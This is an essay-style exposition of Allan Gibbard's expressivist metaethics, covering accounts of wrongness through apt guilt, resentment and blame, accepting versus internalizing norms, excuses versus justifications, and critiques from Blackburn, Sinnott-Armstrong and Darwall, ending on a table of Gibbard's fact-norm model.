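# Moral judgment as accepting norms for guilt and resentment

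## What does it mean to explain a moral judgment by the norms a person accepts?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral words mean and what state of mind people are in when they judge something right or wrong. The philosopher Allan Gibbard set out an influential metaethical theory in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). According to Gibbard, someone who calls an act wrong accepts norms that make guilt apt for the person who did it and resentment apt for others. A norm is a rule or standard, whether or not anyone has put it into words. A feeling is apt when its object merits it, as a real danger merits fear. The theory is a form of expressivism, the view that moral statements get their meaning from the attitudes they express rather than from facts they describe.

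Suppose a man alone in a friend's study finds a bundle of private letters in a drawer and reads them. A bystander sees him through the open door and later says that what he did was wrong. Gibbard proposes that the bystander is endorsing a standard for feelings, by which the man ought to feel guilty and the friend would be right to resent him. One could instead take the remark as describing a fact about the act, just as one might report that the letters were in a drawer, or as venting a feeling, more like a gasp than a report.

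Her sentence has the same grammar as any other report, and she would happily add that it is true, which suggests that she is describing a fact. But it is hard to say which fact. If "wrong" meant "harmful", a person would contradict herself by thinking that the man did wrong although the friend never found out and nothing came of it, and she plainly doesn't. Howard Nye's *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices* (2022) lists some of the things that people have thought wrong in themselves, including harming others, failing to prevent harm, using drugs, breaching etiquette, cloning organisms and uttering certain curse words. Many of these people were mistaken about what is wrong, but they all knew what "wrong" means. If the word were defined by one feature of acts, such as failing to maximize happiness, their moral mistakes would count as mistakes about its meaning.

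Some philosophers reply that wrongness is a fact of its own kind, which cannot be defined in other terms. G. E. Moore said the same of goodness in 1903. This view fits the grammar of moral claims, but its defenders must still explain what sort of property wrongness is and how anyone detects it. Simon Blackburn (2022) observes in *Assessing Feelings* that philosophers who want to fit morality into the natural world are rarely satisfied with this view.

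Expressivists instead start by asking what it is to think that reading the letters was wrong. They answer that it is a state of mind more like wanting, feeling or planning than like believing that there are letters in a drawer. The sentence "Reading the letters was wrong" gets its meaning from the state it expresses. Expressing a state is different from reporting it. A yawn expresses boredom without stating anything, but someone who says "I am bored" makes a claim about herself that could be false. An expressivist therefore denies that the bystander is talking about her own psychology. If she were, a second witness who answered "No, it wasn't wrong" would be describing a different person's psychology and so would not contradict her.

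Most discussion of expressivism starts from emotivism, the version that the English philosopher A. J. Ayer defended in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Ayer argued that telling someone "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing beyond "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" merely shows the speaker's disapproval, as if he had spoken the shorter sentence "in a peculiar tone of horror". On this view, the bystander's "wrong" expresses disapproval as a gasp would, and her remark is neither true nor false. Later expressivists mostly dropped that last conclusion. For Gibbard, calling a remark true is chiefly a way of agreeing with it, so the bystander can call her own remark true without believing in any special moral fact.

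An old complaint against Ayer is that explaining moral judgment by moral disapproval is empty if that disapproval just is the belief that an act is wrong. Gibbard (2022), in *Reply to Commentators*, thinks Ayer can meet the complaint by describing what the attitude does. For instance, to favor something is to tend to promote it, and that description contains no moral words. A theory based on guilt and resentment needs a similar description of those feelings.

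Expressivists also have to explain how moral words work in conditional sentences. A person who has not made up her mind about the man can still say, "If it was wrong to read the letters, it was wrong to copy them." She expresses no disapproval of either act, yet "wrong" seems to mean the same thing in her sentence as in the bystander's. Otherwise nobody could combine the two remarks and conclude that copying the letters was wrong. This is called the Frege-Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach, and expressivists since Ayer have put much of their effort into it. Gibbard starts from states of mind that can disagree with one another, as beliefs can, and builds a logic on those disagreements.

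A gasp also falls short of a judgment because a person can disapprove of something without judging it wrong. In the 1960s young men began to wear their hair long, and Gibbard noticed that he disapproved. He asked himself whether anything was really wrong with long hair on men, and answered no. Blackburn retells the episode as the central example in his long-running discussion with Gibbard. If calling something wrong were only venting disapproval, Gibbard's disapproval would have been enough for him to judge long hair wrong, yet he rejected that judgment.

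Judging a feeling inapt is different from finding it unpleasant or useless, because a person can want to be rid of an apt feeling. Blackburn borrows an example from Gibbard in which someone feels outrage at bullying, cannot do anything to stop it, and finds that the outrage only depresses him. He has a good reason to wish the outrage away, but it is no reason to think that bullying doesn't deserve it. An emotivist might say that Gibbard only had two feelings, disapproval of the hair and dislike of his own disapproval, but that would leave out his judgment that the disapproval was inapt.

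The same man shows how a judgment can outlast the feeling. Suppose he gets his wish and no longer feels anything about bullying. He can still think that it is wrong, much as Blackburn's jaded connoisseur can tell that a wine is excellent although he no longer enjoys any wine. The bystander in the study might also be a retired detective who has watched people read other people's letters for thirty years and feels nothing when she says that it was wrong. The emotivist can reply that moral words usually go with feeling, or that the speaker would feel something on a better day. These replies cover many cases, but they hardly fit the connoisseur, who may never enjoy wine again.

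Gibbard's proposal accounts for both the long hair and the detective. He felt disapproval of the hair but accepted no norm that made it apt, while the detective accepts a norm that makes anger apt but doesn't feel angry. Accepting a norm, in Gibbard's sense, is a state that shows itself in avowing the norm in discussion and tending to be guided by it. The proposal depends heavily on whether there is such a state.

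### Guilt, resentment, indignation and blame

A lecture on free will had already made the feelings in the theory a philosophical subject. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson asked whether people could go on holding one another responsible if determinism were true, or roughly, if earlier causes settled everything anyone did. He started with how people react to those they deal with, rather than with punishment. Someone who treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me may hurt me as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but I resent the contemptuous person in a way that I don't resent the helper, because I mind the attitude that the act displays. Strawson argued that resentment rests on a demand for some degree of goodwill from others, and that people feel resentment when this demand seems to go unmet.

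Resentment is anger at someone for how they have treated you. The friend who comes back and finds the letters out of order feels it toward the man. Indignation is the same anger on someone else's behalf, and the bystander feels it if she feels anything. Strawson called it the "vicarious analogue" of resentment, though he allowed that people can also be indignant on their own account. When people turn the demand on themselves, they feel guilt, a painful feeling about something they have done that typically moves them to make amends. The man who feels it confesses, or at least puts the letters back and never opens the drawer again. Strawson grouped guilt with remorse, compunction and the sense of being bound or obliged to do something. Unlike guilt, that sense can come before the act.

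Blame is the attitude of holding someone accountable for an act, and it includes resentment, indignation and guilt. Stephen Darwall (2022), in *A Gibbardian Account of (Narrow) Moral Concepts*, adds it to Gibbard's formula because resentment belongs to victims and people who identify with them, while anyone can blame a wrongdoer, including the wrongdoer. A person can blame someone in this sense without saying so. If the bystander reads other people's letters herself, her hypocrisy puts her in a poor position to scold the man, but it doesn't affect whether he deserves blame.

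People also offer pleas to avoid blame. Strawson separated pleas such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed" from pleas such as "He's only a child". If the man thought the letters were his own, the friend has no cause to resent this act, but people can still resent the man for other acts. A small child, or a person in the grip of an insane delusion, is for the time being hardly a candidate for resentment at all. Both kinds of plea are excuses, which make blame inapt although the act was wrong. A justification makes the act not wrong, as it might be if the friend had gone missing, was in danger, and the letters were the only clue to where he was. Strawson's list of pleas mixes excuses with justifications, putting "It was the only way" beside "He didn't mean to". Darwall distinguishes them, as anyone who explains wrongness through blame must, because an excused act would otherwise count as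 not wrong.

### Mill and Ewing

The idea that wrongness is connected to such reactions is much older than Strawson's lecture. In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill remarks that we do not call an act wrong unless we mean that the person ought to be punished for it in some way, by law, or failing that by the opinion of other people, or failing that by "the reproaches of his own conscience". A court is unlikely to punish the man in the study. His friends may think less of him if they hear of what he did, but if they never do, only his conscience can punish him. Mill is describing what the word "wrong" implies, so a person can accept his point and still think it better, all things considered, to let the man off. Gibbard took over the last two items on Mill's list, the opinion of others and conscience, which are close to indignation and guilt.

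Mill's remark still contains the word "ought", so it does not turn moral language into psychology. Many people would reproach a man for long hair, but that does not settle whether they ought to. In 1939 the British philosopher A. C. Ewing suggested a way to organize this remaining "ought". As Darwall describes it, Ewing's proposal combines one basic notion, which Ewing liked to call fittingness, with different attitudes to yield different evaluative ideas. The desirable is what it is fitting to desire, the estimable is what it is fitting to esteem, the credible is what one ought to believe, and blameworthy conduct is conduct that it is fitting to blame. Nye finds the scheme attractive mainly because it explains how moral judgments are related to judgments about what to believe or admire. They share the basic notion but involve different attitudes. Someone who objects to cloning and someone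 who objects to curse words can also both be making moral judgments on this scheme, since both can think guilt and anger fitting and disagree only about which conduct makes those feelings fitting.

Ewing left fittingness unanalyzed, so a critic who found Moore's indefinable goodness mysterious could make the same complaint about Ewing's fittingness. Gibbard treats fittingness as Ayer had treated wrongness. He asks what it is to think a feeling fitting, rather than what fact makes it fitting, and answers that it is to accept norms that permit or require the feeling. In his reply, he grants that he may count as a "warrant primitivist", someone who takes the notion of an apt or warranted feeling as basic. But he hopes to identify the notion by the role such thoughts play in human psychology, and he concedes that psychologists may find no such role.

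### Narrow and wide morality

Some questions about how to act don't involve guilt or resentment. Suppose the man learns from the letters what his friends say about him, and is miserable for a month. He was foolish to read them, but his foolishness gives nobody grounds for anger. Gibbard distinguishes wide morality, which covers every question of how it makes sense to act, from narrow morality, the part that concerns right, wrong, duty and blame. The analysis in terms of guilt and resentment applies only to narrow morality. Bernard Williams drew a similar distinction in 1985 between asking how one should live and asking what one's duty is.

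A case from Darwall shows why blame is a plausible place to put the boundary. Someone could do a great deal of good for strangers by making a very great sacrifice. Two observers agree that this would be the morally best thing to do, but one thinks she must do it and the other thinks the sacrifice leaves her free to decline. They seem to understand each other, so being required must be different from being best. On Darwall's reading, they disagree about whether she would deserve blame if she declined without an excuse.

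This distinction also divides theories that people usually classify as ethics. Derek Parfit described a view on which everyone has most reason to do whatever would make things go best, judged impartially. He suggested that this view, like egoism, might be a rival to morality rather than a theory of it, because someone could hold it without ever calling an act wrong. Such a person would still have views on many questions of wide morality, and would think suffering bad and worth preventing.

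The people in these examples have all felt guilt and resentment, even the detective, who presumably felt them once. Strawson doubted that a person could have one of resentment, indignation and guilt fully developed without any trace of the other two; anyone who did would be "a moral idiot or a saint". He thought we would tend to stop placing obligations on an agent who had no capacity for guilt or any other such attitude toward himself. That is a point about how others would treat the agent, and it leaves open what the agent could think. A being that has never felt guilt about its own acts or resentment at anyone else's might still know what the letters contained and what the friend lost when the man read them, and have views about what it makes sense to do. If it says that reading them was wrong, can it mean what the bystander means?

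## What is it to accept a norm?

On Gibbard's theory, a being that cannot accept norms cannot judge anything wrong, whatever it feels. The fourth chapter of *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* begins its account of accepting a norm by distinguishing it from internalizing one, which means having the habits of action and feeling that the norm prescribes.

People who grew up in the same place usually stand about the same distance apart when they talk. If a stranger comes closer, they feel uneasy and step back, often without noticing. They have internalized a norm of conversational distance, although most of them have never thought about it and could not say what the distance is. Accepting a norm is more like taking a position. Harold (2008), in *Can Expressivists Tell the Difference Between Beauty and Moral Goodness?*, describes acceptance as conscious and as disposing a person to avow the norm, whereas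 people are sometimes unaware of the norms they have internalized. He imagines a woman who discovers an aversion to seeing gay couples show affection, but who judges such affection permissible and even admirable. She has internalized a norm against it but accepts a norm that permits it. Gibbard was in much the same position about long hair on men.

### Milgram's volunteers

Gibbard illustrates the difference with psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. Milgram rigged a draw so that each volunteer became the "teacher" and a man working for Milgram became the "learner". The volunteer felt one mild shock himself so that he would believe in the machine. He then set the learner a memory task and gave him a shock for every mistake, each one stronger than the last. The shocks were fake, and the learner only acted as if he felt them. In the version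 that Milgram published first, in 1963, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and then stopped answering. Whenever the volunteer hesitated, a man in a laboratory coat told him to go on. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

Many of them sweated, trembled and protested as they did it. People also did not expect this of one another. When Milgram described the procedure to 14 psychology students and asked how many people would go to the end, they guessed about one in a hundred on average.

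Almost anyone who discusses the case from a distance will say that the teacher must stop, and that the learner's safety matters far more than cooperating. The volunteers presumably accepted this too. But they had also internalized norms of doing one's part and following the person in charge, and those norms controlled what they did in the laboratory. Gibbard describes them as "in the grip of" a norm.

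Milgram's volunteers differ from someone at a party who keeps eating nuts though she thinks she has had enough. Her appetite overrides her norm, but the volunteers had no appetite for giving shocks. They had norms both for giving the shocks and for refusing, and they acted against the norm they would have defended. If there were only one way of having a norm, it would be hard to say more about their conflict than that one norm was stronger.

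This reading depends on what the volunteers thought at the time. A man who believed that the scientist knew best and that the research was worth the learner's pain accepted the norm he followed, so he doesn't illustrate Gibbard's distinction. A man who protested that he shouldn't be doing this and then pressed the next switch illustrates it much better. His protests and trembling also suggest that the norm he accepted had some effect on him, though too little to stop him.

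### Avowal and governance

People often work out together what to do, think or feel in a situation that none of them is currently in. Gibbard calls this normative discussion. Villagers do this when they argue in a wet winter about how to share the river if the summer is dry. Gibbard draws two marks of accepting a norm from such discussion.

One mark of accepting a norm is that a person is disposed to avow it in normative discussion when he isn't censoring himself out of fear or tact. He also faces demands for consistency. If a villager says that each household should take water according to its size, someone will ask why the villager's brother, who lives alone, takes so much. The villager must then give up the principle, criticize his brother or find a relevant difference.

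The other mark is normative governance, in which what people work out in this way influences what they do, think and feel when they meet such a situation. When the drought comes, the villager closes his sluice once he has had his share and gets angry at a neighbor who leaves his open.

Gibbard then defines accepting a norm by its effects, as "whatever psychic state, if any, gives rise to" avowal and governance together. Doctors similarly named AIDS in 1982 after a pattern of illnesses that kept occurring together, a year before anyone isolated the virus behind it. Gibbard includes "if any" because avowal and governance might turn out to have no single cause.

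Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, objects to both marks. His philosophy students often defend extreme libertarianism or nihilism without self-censorship, to see whether they can do it consistently, even though they don't believe these views. Gibbard could answer that these students are only trying out a position, whereas avowal has to be sincere. He would then need to explain sincerity without defining it as avowing what one accepts, because he is using avowal to explain acceptance.

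The objection to governance is more serious. Sinnott-Armstrong says he could conclude that he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities and still have no motivation to do so, if he were sure that nobody would catch him and that he wouldn't feel guilty. If accepting a norm requires governance, Gibbard has to say that Sinnott-Armstrong wouldn't accept the norm in that case, which seems false. If it doesn't, the only remaining mark of acceptance is avowal, which isn't distinctively expressivist, because a philosopher who thinks that moral judgments describe facts can also agree that people are disposed to avow their moral beliefs.

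Gibbard can reply that a tendency need not show itself on every occasion, just as a fragile glass need not break if someone packs it in straw. The man with the betting income might still advise his daughter to declare hers, or feel awkward when he complains about other people's tax evasion. Either would be some sign that the norm governs him. The retired detective who feels nothing about the letters is also governed by the norm against reading them if she keeps out of other people's drawers. But suppose the man's conclusion never affects what he does or feels, in this case or any other. Gibbard would have to say that he is only mouthing the words, and Sinnott-Armstrong would say that he believes them. I don't think the example can decide between them, because it is unclear what ordinary people would say about a man like that.

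### Why people who talk would need such a state

Gibbard suggests that natural selection gave people this combination of tendencies because it helped them coordinate. Early humans depended on one another for food and protection, and in many situations each did best by doing what the others expected. Two hunters who both insist on the larger share of a deer may fight over it, and either would usually do better with the smaller share than with a serious wound. Both benefit if they already agree, even roughly, about who should get what.

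Internalized norms can do some of this without any discussion. Blackburn mentions the bow a dog makes to show that it is willing to play. If a coyote bows and then attacks while its partner is off guard, the pack shuns it. The coyotes enforce a convention without ever having discussed it.

But habits of this kind are of little help in situations that seldom come up. People who can talk can agree on how to divide a stranded whale before one washes ashore, but their agreement is useless unless it affects how they act when the time comes. A tendency to reach agreement in discussion would therefore have been of little use without a tendency to act on the result, so Gibbard expects to find the two together. He also thinks that being persuadable was an advantage only up to a point. Someone who could never be persuaded would gain little from normative discussion and would risk ostracism, and someone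 who gave in to every demand would be easy to manipulate.

Gibbard admits that this is speculation and invites others to investigate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* asks whether the human capacity for normative guidance is an adaptation or a by-product of general intelligence and a talent for learning from others. If it is a by-product, Gibbard's definition would still hold, since avowal and governance could exist whatever produced them, but he would lose his explanation of why they occur together.

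Sinnott-Armstrong also doubts that the benefits of discussion can explain as much as Gibbard wants them to. Gibbard says inconsistency is bad partly because people stop taking an inconsistent person's claims seriously, so he loses the benefits of normative discussion. But an audience may fail to notice a contradiction, or may have good reasons to keep talking. Sinnott-Armstrong says he keeps talking to his boss even though his boss's views are inconsistent, and there is still something wrong with those views.

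The definition of accepting a norm doesn't mention species, although the evolutionary story makes it look like something only humans can do. Jonathan Birch, in an abstract in *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), reports that Gibbard portrayed accepting a norm as dependent on language and unique to humans, but thought that other animals, such as dogs, could be in the grip of one. The definition requires a state that leads to avowal and governance, and the restriction to humans seems to come from the further claim that only humans have the language for normative discussion. A Martian who argued about how to share water, changed her mind when someone caught her in a contradiction, and took only her share when the drought came would meet the definition as well as any villager, but a parrot that had learned to say "Take only your share" would not.

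Gibbard introduces governance as the influence that normative discussion must presumably have if its biological function is to coordinate people. He uses the word "governance" for the influence itself, and the function is his reason for expecting the influence to exist. On the more natural reading, then, a creature could accept norms without sharing our evolutionary history. A stricter reading would make the function part of the definition, so that such a creature could have only an imitation of governance.

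The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* surveys the current debate over whether any other animals have norms. Evidence that an ape punished cheats would not settle much about whether it accepted a norm in Gibbard's sense. The ape might have internalized a norm, as the coyotes seem to have done, without being able to take a position on it.

### From accepting norms to planning

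People sometimes accept norms for themselves alone. A woman may accept a norm against drinking alcohol and see nothing irrational in other people's drinking. Gibbard's 1990 theory uses higher norms, which are norms about which norms to accept, to distinguish her from someone who thinks drinking is irrational for everybody. That person also accepts a higher norm that requires accepting the norm against drinking. The woman's higher norm permits her to accept the norm against drinking but also permits at least one alternative. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that a person could treat the higher norm as a personal commitment too. Gibbard would then need a still higher norm to rule this out, and the same question would arise about that norm.

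*Thinking How to Live* (2003) describes normative judgment differently: to judge what another person ought to do is to plan what to do if one were that person. Gibbard explains in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* that in 1990 he wrote of accepting a system of norms, and that he later described the same thing in terms of planning or restrictions on planning. On this account, to conclude that something is "the thing to do" is to plan to do it.

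Plans have some advantages over norm-acceptance as a starting point. They are more familiar, since everyone makes them, and they need to be consistent in a way that simple desires don't. Someone can want both to go to a party and to stay at home without making a mistake, but she makes one if she plans to do both. An expressivist can use this kind of conflict between plans to explain how moral judgments contradict one another.

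Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, explains the theory with the example of a dry throat. If he says that he ought to drink because his throat is dry, he expresses a decision to drink. If you say it of him, you express a plan to drink if you are in his shoes. Now suppose that Jeremy plans to drink if in Daskal's shoes and Alice plans not to. The theory should count them as disagreeing, but Jeremy may be planning for Jeremy with a dry throat and Alice for Alice with a dry throat, in which case each could accept the other's plan. Gibbard avoids this by making the agent's identity part of the situation. Jeremy and Alice must both plan for being Daskal, with his throat and everything else about him, so their plans conflict.

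In the case of the letters, the bystander has a plan for what to do if she is that man, curious and alone in his friend's study with the drawer open. She will never be him and doesn't have to think she could be. She also plans to feel guilt if she is the man who read the letters, and resentment if she is the friend who finds them out of order.

Planning for someone else's life raises a question about whose judgment to rely on. Daskal discusses Gibbard's example of Socrates in prison, choosing between escape and the hemlock. Suppose that on careful reflection Socrates would choose the hemlock, while his wife Xanthippe would choose escape. Gibbard advises us to look for people we can trust and plan as they do. Xanthippe trusts her own considered judgment, so she plans to escape if she is Socrates. But she also thinks that anyone in Socrates's position should trust Socrates's considered judgment,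 so for that position she plans to plan to drink the hemlock. She can then say that he planned as he should have but did not do the thing to do. Daskal objects that any reason for deferring to Socrates about how to plan is an equally good reason for deferring to him about what to do. I find this objection persuasive, but it counts against one use of the theory, not against the idea of planning for another person's situation.

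The word "plan" causes some trouble. I can't plan to resent someone at noon in the way I can plan to catch a train. Permissions are also a problem. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that he can judge that he is permitted to go skydiving and have no motivation to go. He certainly has no plan to. In 2022 Gibbard replaced talk of planning with talk of permitting, requiring and forbidding oneself to do or feel things. A man can permit himself to skydive and never do it. The permission still makes a difference, because if he did jump, he would not think he had broken a rule. This wording is close to that of 1990, since norms permit, require and forbid. In his 2022 replies Gibbard still describes his theory as one about states of accepting norms.

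### Blackburn's alternative

Blackburn agrees with Gibbard that people can judge their own feelings unwarranted, and has no objection to calling this "accepting a norm", but he doubts that it takes a special state of mind. Gibbard disapproved of long hair on men but judged his disapproval unwarranted. Blackburn thinks this case can be explained by the ordinary attitudes that David Hume appealed to in the eighteenth century, such as desire, aversion, pride and shame, in creatures who care about one another's opinions.

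Blackburn thinks there was more to Gibbard's attitude than disliking the hair and wanting not to dislike it. Satan knows that he is evil but may have no desire to change, so judging one's own attitudes bad can't be the same as wanting to be rid of them. Blackburn thinks that Satan must at least regret his fall or wish that he had been different. He adds that people often doubt their own reactions. A woman who enjoyed a play may suspect that it was boring and that she liked it only because her daughter was in it. Someone who sees a cloth as brown may wonder whether the yellowish light is misleading him. Both hesitate to trust their reactions, though neither is making a moral judgment.

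His explanation is that people rely on one another's verdicts. If I tell you that a play is gripping and you find it boring, you will take my next recommendation less seriously. So I have a reason to check whether my enjoyment came from the play or from something peculiar to me. In moral matters people care even more about reaching what Hume called a common point of view. According to Hume, a man who calls someone his enemy speaks for himself, but when he calls someone vicious he expects his whole audience to agree. Blackburn suggests that the right reasons for a verdict are those people can offer one another from this shared position. A mother's cheerfulness is a reason for calling her admirable. If a tyrant rewards everyone who admires her as a mother, people have a motive for praising her, but the reward doesn't show anything admirable about her.

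Someone who tells his friends that young men with long hair should be ashamed is inviting them to look for a fault. If they find nothing wrong with the young men, he has criticized them unjustly and lost some credibility as a judge of people. Blackburn thinks that discomfort at running this risk, similar to that of nearly committing a social gaffe, explains much of what Gibbard felt.

In his reply, Gibbard admires much of Blackburn's account but argues that it keeps assuming the notion of warrant it is supposed to explain. Blackburn speaks of desires that seem inappropriate to their objects, but "inappropriate" here seems to mean "unwarranted". He also speaks of being able to defend a feeling, but a person can defend a feeling as generous or engaging without showing that it is warranted. Shame doesn't explain warrant either, because a person can think a feeling unwarranted without being ashamed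 of it. Being able to offer one another reasons is also not enough, since the reasons can be specious.

The long-hair case shows the difficulty. In many American towns in the 1960s, a man who called long hair disgraceful could expect nearly everyone he knew to agree, and could lose some standing by saying otherwise, but the disapproval was still unwarranted. Blackburn sees this problem and says that the aim is a properly grounded view rather than agreement with a crowd. Any future audience we imagine must merit its authority. But an audience presumably merits authority when its reactions are the ones worth trusting, and Gibbard can ask what it is to think reactions worth trusting without thinking them warranted. I think Gibbard is right on this point.

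Blackburn can still reply that he never meant to give a definition. He might describe a cluster of things that typically go with judging a feeling unwarranted, such as embarrassment, reluctance to speak up and fear of losing credit, without claiming that any of them is essential. Gibbard anticipates this reply and concedes that such a description may be the best anyone can do if his own hypothesis fails. He conjectures, as an empirical matter, that a distinct psychological state of accepting norms explains what all thoughts about warrant have in common. Since standard psychology contains no such state, he even allows that it may be reasonable to bet against his hypothesis.

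The evidence so far gives Gibbard limited support. Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, thinks there is a powerful case that human minds have a psychological system dedicated to norms and norm-guided behavior, but no convincing case yet that this system has its own kind of motivation. Norms might instead move people through motives they already have for other reasons, such as fear or a wish to belong, which would fit Blackburn's view. Gibbard's definition requires a state that produces both avowal and governance, but that state could get its force from other motives, so the definition doesn't strictly require a special kind of motivation.

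It is less clear that accepting a norm is a single state. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* lists several rival explanations of how people learn, follow and enforce social norms. Some appeal to reinforcement learning or the reduction of prediction errors, others to shared intentions or to adaptations specifically for acquiring norms. The paper proposes a framework it calls normative pluralism. If several mechanisms are involved, "whatever psychic state" may not pick out a single state. But much of this research concerns how people come to conform to norms and enforce them, which they could do by internalizing norms without accepting them. Gibbard's conjecture is about the further link between the positions people take in discussion and what they later do and feel. Milgram's volunteers had internalized plenty of norms, and the question is whether what they would have said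 in a calm discussion influenced them at all once the learner began pounding on the wall.

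## How do norms for guilt and resentment add up to a judgment that an act is wrong?

Gibbard's first formula, from 1990, is that an act is wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty about it and for others to resent him for it. Gibbard uses "rational" for whatever makes sense, so a rational feeling is an apt one.

Gibbard saw that the formula fails when someone has an excuse. Nye retells his counterexample, in which someone overcome by grief lashes out at a friend offering condolences. Suppose she tells him that he never cared about the dead man and throws him out of the house. It would be petty of him to resent her, and guilt may not be apt for her either. But she still treated him wrongly, or she would not need an excuse. If neither feeling is apt, the formula implies that she did nothing wrong.

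Gibbard's repair uses guilt and resentment to define blame, and then uses blame to define wrongness. A person is to blame for an act if it is rational for her to feel guilty and for others to resent her for it. The standards for wrongness are those that an agent is prima facie to blame for not using to rule out acts, and an act is wrong if it violates them. "Prima facie" means that blame is apt unless something defeats it. The mourner failed to use a standard against insulting people who come to comfort her. She would normally be to blame for that, so her outburst was wrong, but her grief defeats the blame.

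On this wording, people use the standards to rule out some options while deciding what to do, and guilt comes later if they fail to meet them. Nye has since persuaded Gibbard to define wrongness in terms of a feeling of obligation that comes before the act.

Darwall puts the repair more simply. He says an obligatory act is "of a kind it would be blameworthy to omit without excuse", so a wrong act is of a kind it would be blameworthy to do without excuse. Because the definition refers to a kind of act, the mourner's outburst can be wrong even though it was not itself blameworthy. Mason (2023), in *Morality and Blame*, defends a similar version, on which an act is wrong if it violates standards that the agent would be blameworthy for violating without a moral excuse.

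Few people who call an act wrong have ever thought about whether resentment is apt, even though these formulas look like dictionary definitions. Mason therefore presents his version as partly a proposal about which concept to use. One of his models is Gibbard, who wrote in 1990 that we should judge an analysis by how much it explains. Sinnott-Armstrong holds Gibbard to a stricter standard, since Gibbard also says that his subject is everyday normative thought and talk. An analysis of everyday thought can depart a little from ordinary usage, but not so far that it implies the mourner did nothing wrong.

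### Excuses and justifications

The repaired formulas all depend on a distinction between excuses and justifications. If an excuse were whatever makes a wrong act blameless, the definition of wrongness would be circular. Gibbard concedes in 2022 that this is a fault in his old definition. He thinks one can probably explain what an excuse is without mentioning wrongness, though he doesn't say how.

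Darwall's account of blame suggests a way to distinguish justifications from excuses. He argues that nobody can coherently blame a person while accepting that she had sufficient reason to do what she did. Someone might do both at once, but the two attitudes would conflict much as inconsistent beliefs do, because blame makes a demand and implies that there was no sufficient reason to violate it. A justification can then be something that gave the agent sufficient reason for the act, and an excuse something that makes blame inapt without giving her such a reason. The mourner's grief is an excuse because it gave her no reason to insult her friend. A woman who declines to make a very great sacrifice for strangers may have sufficient reason to do so, and Darwall counts what she would have to give up as a justification. If he is right, she did nothing wrong and needs no excuse.

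The same point helps with an objection from Sinnott-Armstrong. Suppose someone accepts norms on which it is rational to steal your car and also rational to feel guilty afterwards. Gibbard's analysis seems to allow this combination, which makes guilt look like a parking fee that entitles anyone who pays it to park. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that moral norms don't work this way. If Darwall is right, it is incoherent to accept both norms, because guilt is a form of blame and implies that there was no sufficient reason to steal the car. Gibbard now agrees with Darwall and Nye that an act isn't wrong if there is sufficient reason to do it.

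Mason thinks the analysis supports a weaker conclusion, that people always have strong reasons not to do wrong. This leaves open whether other reasons could sometimes be stronger. If they could, guilt might be apt for an act the person had most reason to do, and a defender of the analysis would need another reply to the parking lot objection.

### Apt feelings and useful feelings

The formula would fail in a different way if "rational" meant "useful". Suppose a millionaire pays people to feel guilty about having eaten toast. Anyone who could manage it would have a good reason to, but that would not make eating toast wrong. Conversely, the man whose outrage at bullying only depresses him gains nothing from it, but his outrage is still apt.

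Philosophers call the millionaire's money a reason of the wrong kind for guilt. On Gibbard's view, according to Darwall, it is not a reason for guilt at all, only a reason to want to feel guilty. He treats belief the same way. If a patient would recover faster by believing that she will recover, she has a reason to want that belief, but her wish to get better is not evidence that she will. Darwall makes a similar point about someone who gives up blame out of universal love. This person may have a good reason not to blame a thief, but that reason has no bearing on whether the thief deserves blame.

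Judging a feeling inapt also affects people differently from judging it useless. If the man who is outraged at bullying learns that the "victim" was an actor rehearsing a scene, his outrage will probably fade on its own. If he only concludes that outrage is bad for his health, he will have to do something to calm down, such as going for a walk or not reading the news. Nye thinks that judgments about aptness characteristically influence feelings in this direct way, although he doubts that this is enough to define them.

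It would be surprising if apt feelings had nothing to do with useful ones, given how much people gain from guilt and resentment in general. Gibbard thinks there is such a connection for belief, where the degrees of confidence that a person's evidence warrants are also the ones that will best guide her choices. He hopes something similar holds for feelings but says he doesn't know what it would be.

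### From aptness to accepting norms

The account so far does not depend on expressivism. Darwall points out that his formula suits philosophers who take reasons as basic, and some of them think there are facts about what people have reason to feel. Gibbard disagrees with them and holds that to think guilt apt is to accept norms for it. Someone who says that the mourner's outburst was wrong therefore expresses, rather than reports, her acceptance of norms that make guilt and resentment apt for anyone who does such a thing without an excuse. Like the retired detective, she need not feel anything herself.

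Sinnott-Armstrong notices that Gibbard usually explains "rational" by what norms permit, but sometimes by what they prescribe. Suppose a careful driver hits a child who has run out from behind a van. Many people would think it permissible for her to feel guilty and for the parents to resent her. If permission were enough, they would have to conclude that she did wrong. So judging an act wrong must mean accepting norms that require these feelings. In 2022 Gibbard speaks of what a person "must" feel, meaning that it would be unfitting not to feel it.

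### A model of facts and norms

People often make moral judgments without knowing all the facts, unlike the bystander in the study, who saw what the man did. In Sinnott-Armstrong's summary, Gibbard admitted that his simple analysis could not account for ignorance, communication, naivety or sentences that contain a moral claim as only one part. He therefore added a formal model.

Gibbard's model consists of pairs, each combining a complete way the facts might be with a complete system of norms, which settles what to do and feel in every situation. Each pair settles every moral question. In this model, to make a moral judgment is to rule out all the pairs on which it does not hold.

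Suppose Ann misses an appointment with a friend. She may have been too lazy to get off the sofa, or she may have been in hospital with acute appendicitis. If she was in hospital, she had sufficient reason to stay there, so her absence was justified. Now take two systems of norms. The strict one requires guilt and resentment when someone misses an appointment out of laziness, but not when she is in hospital. The easygoing one never requires them for a missed appointment. This gives four pairs:

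| What happened | System of norms | Did Ann do wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| She was lazy | Strict | Yes |
| She was lazy | Easygoing | No |
| She was in hospital | Strict | No |
| She was in hospital | Easygoing | No |

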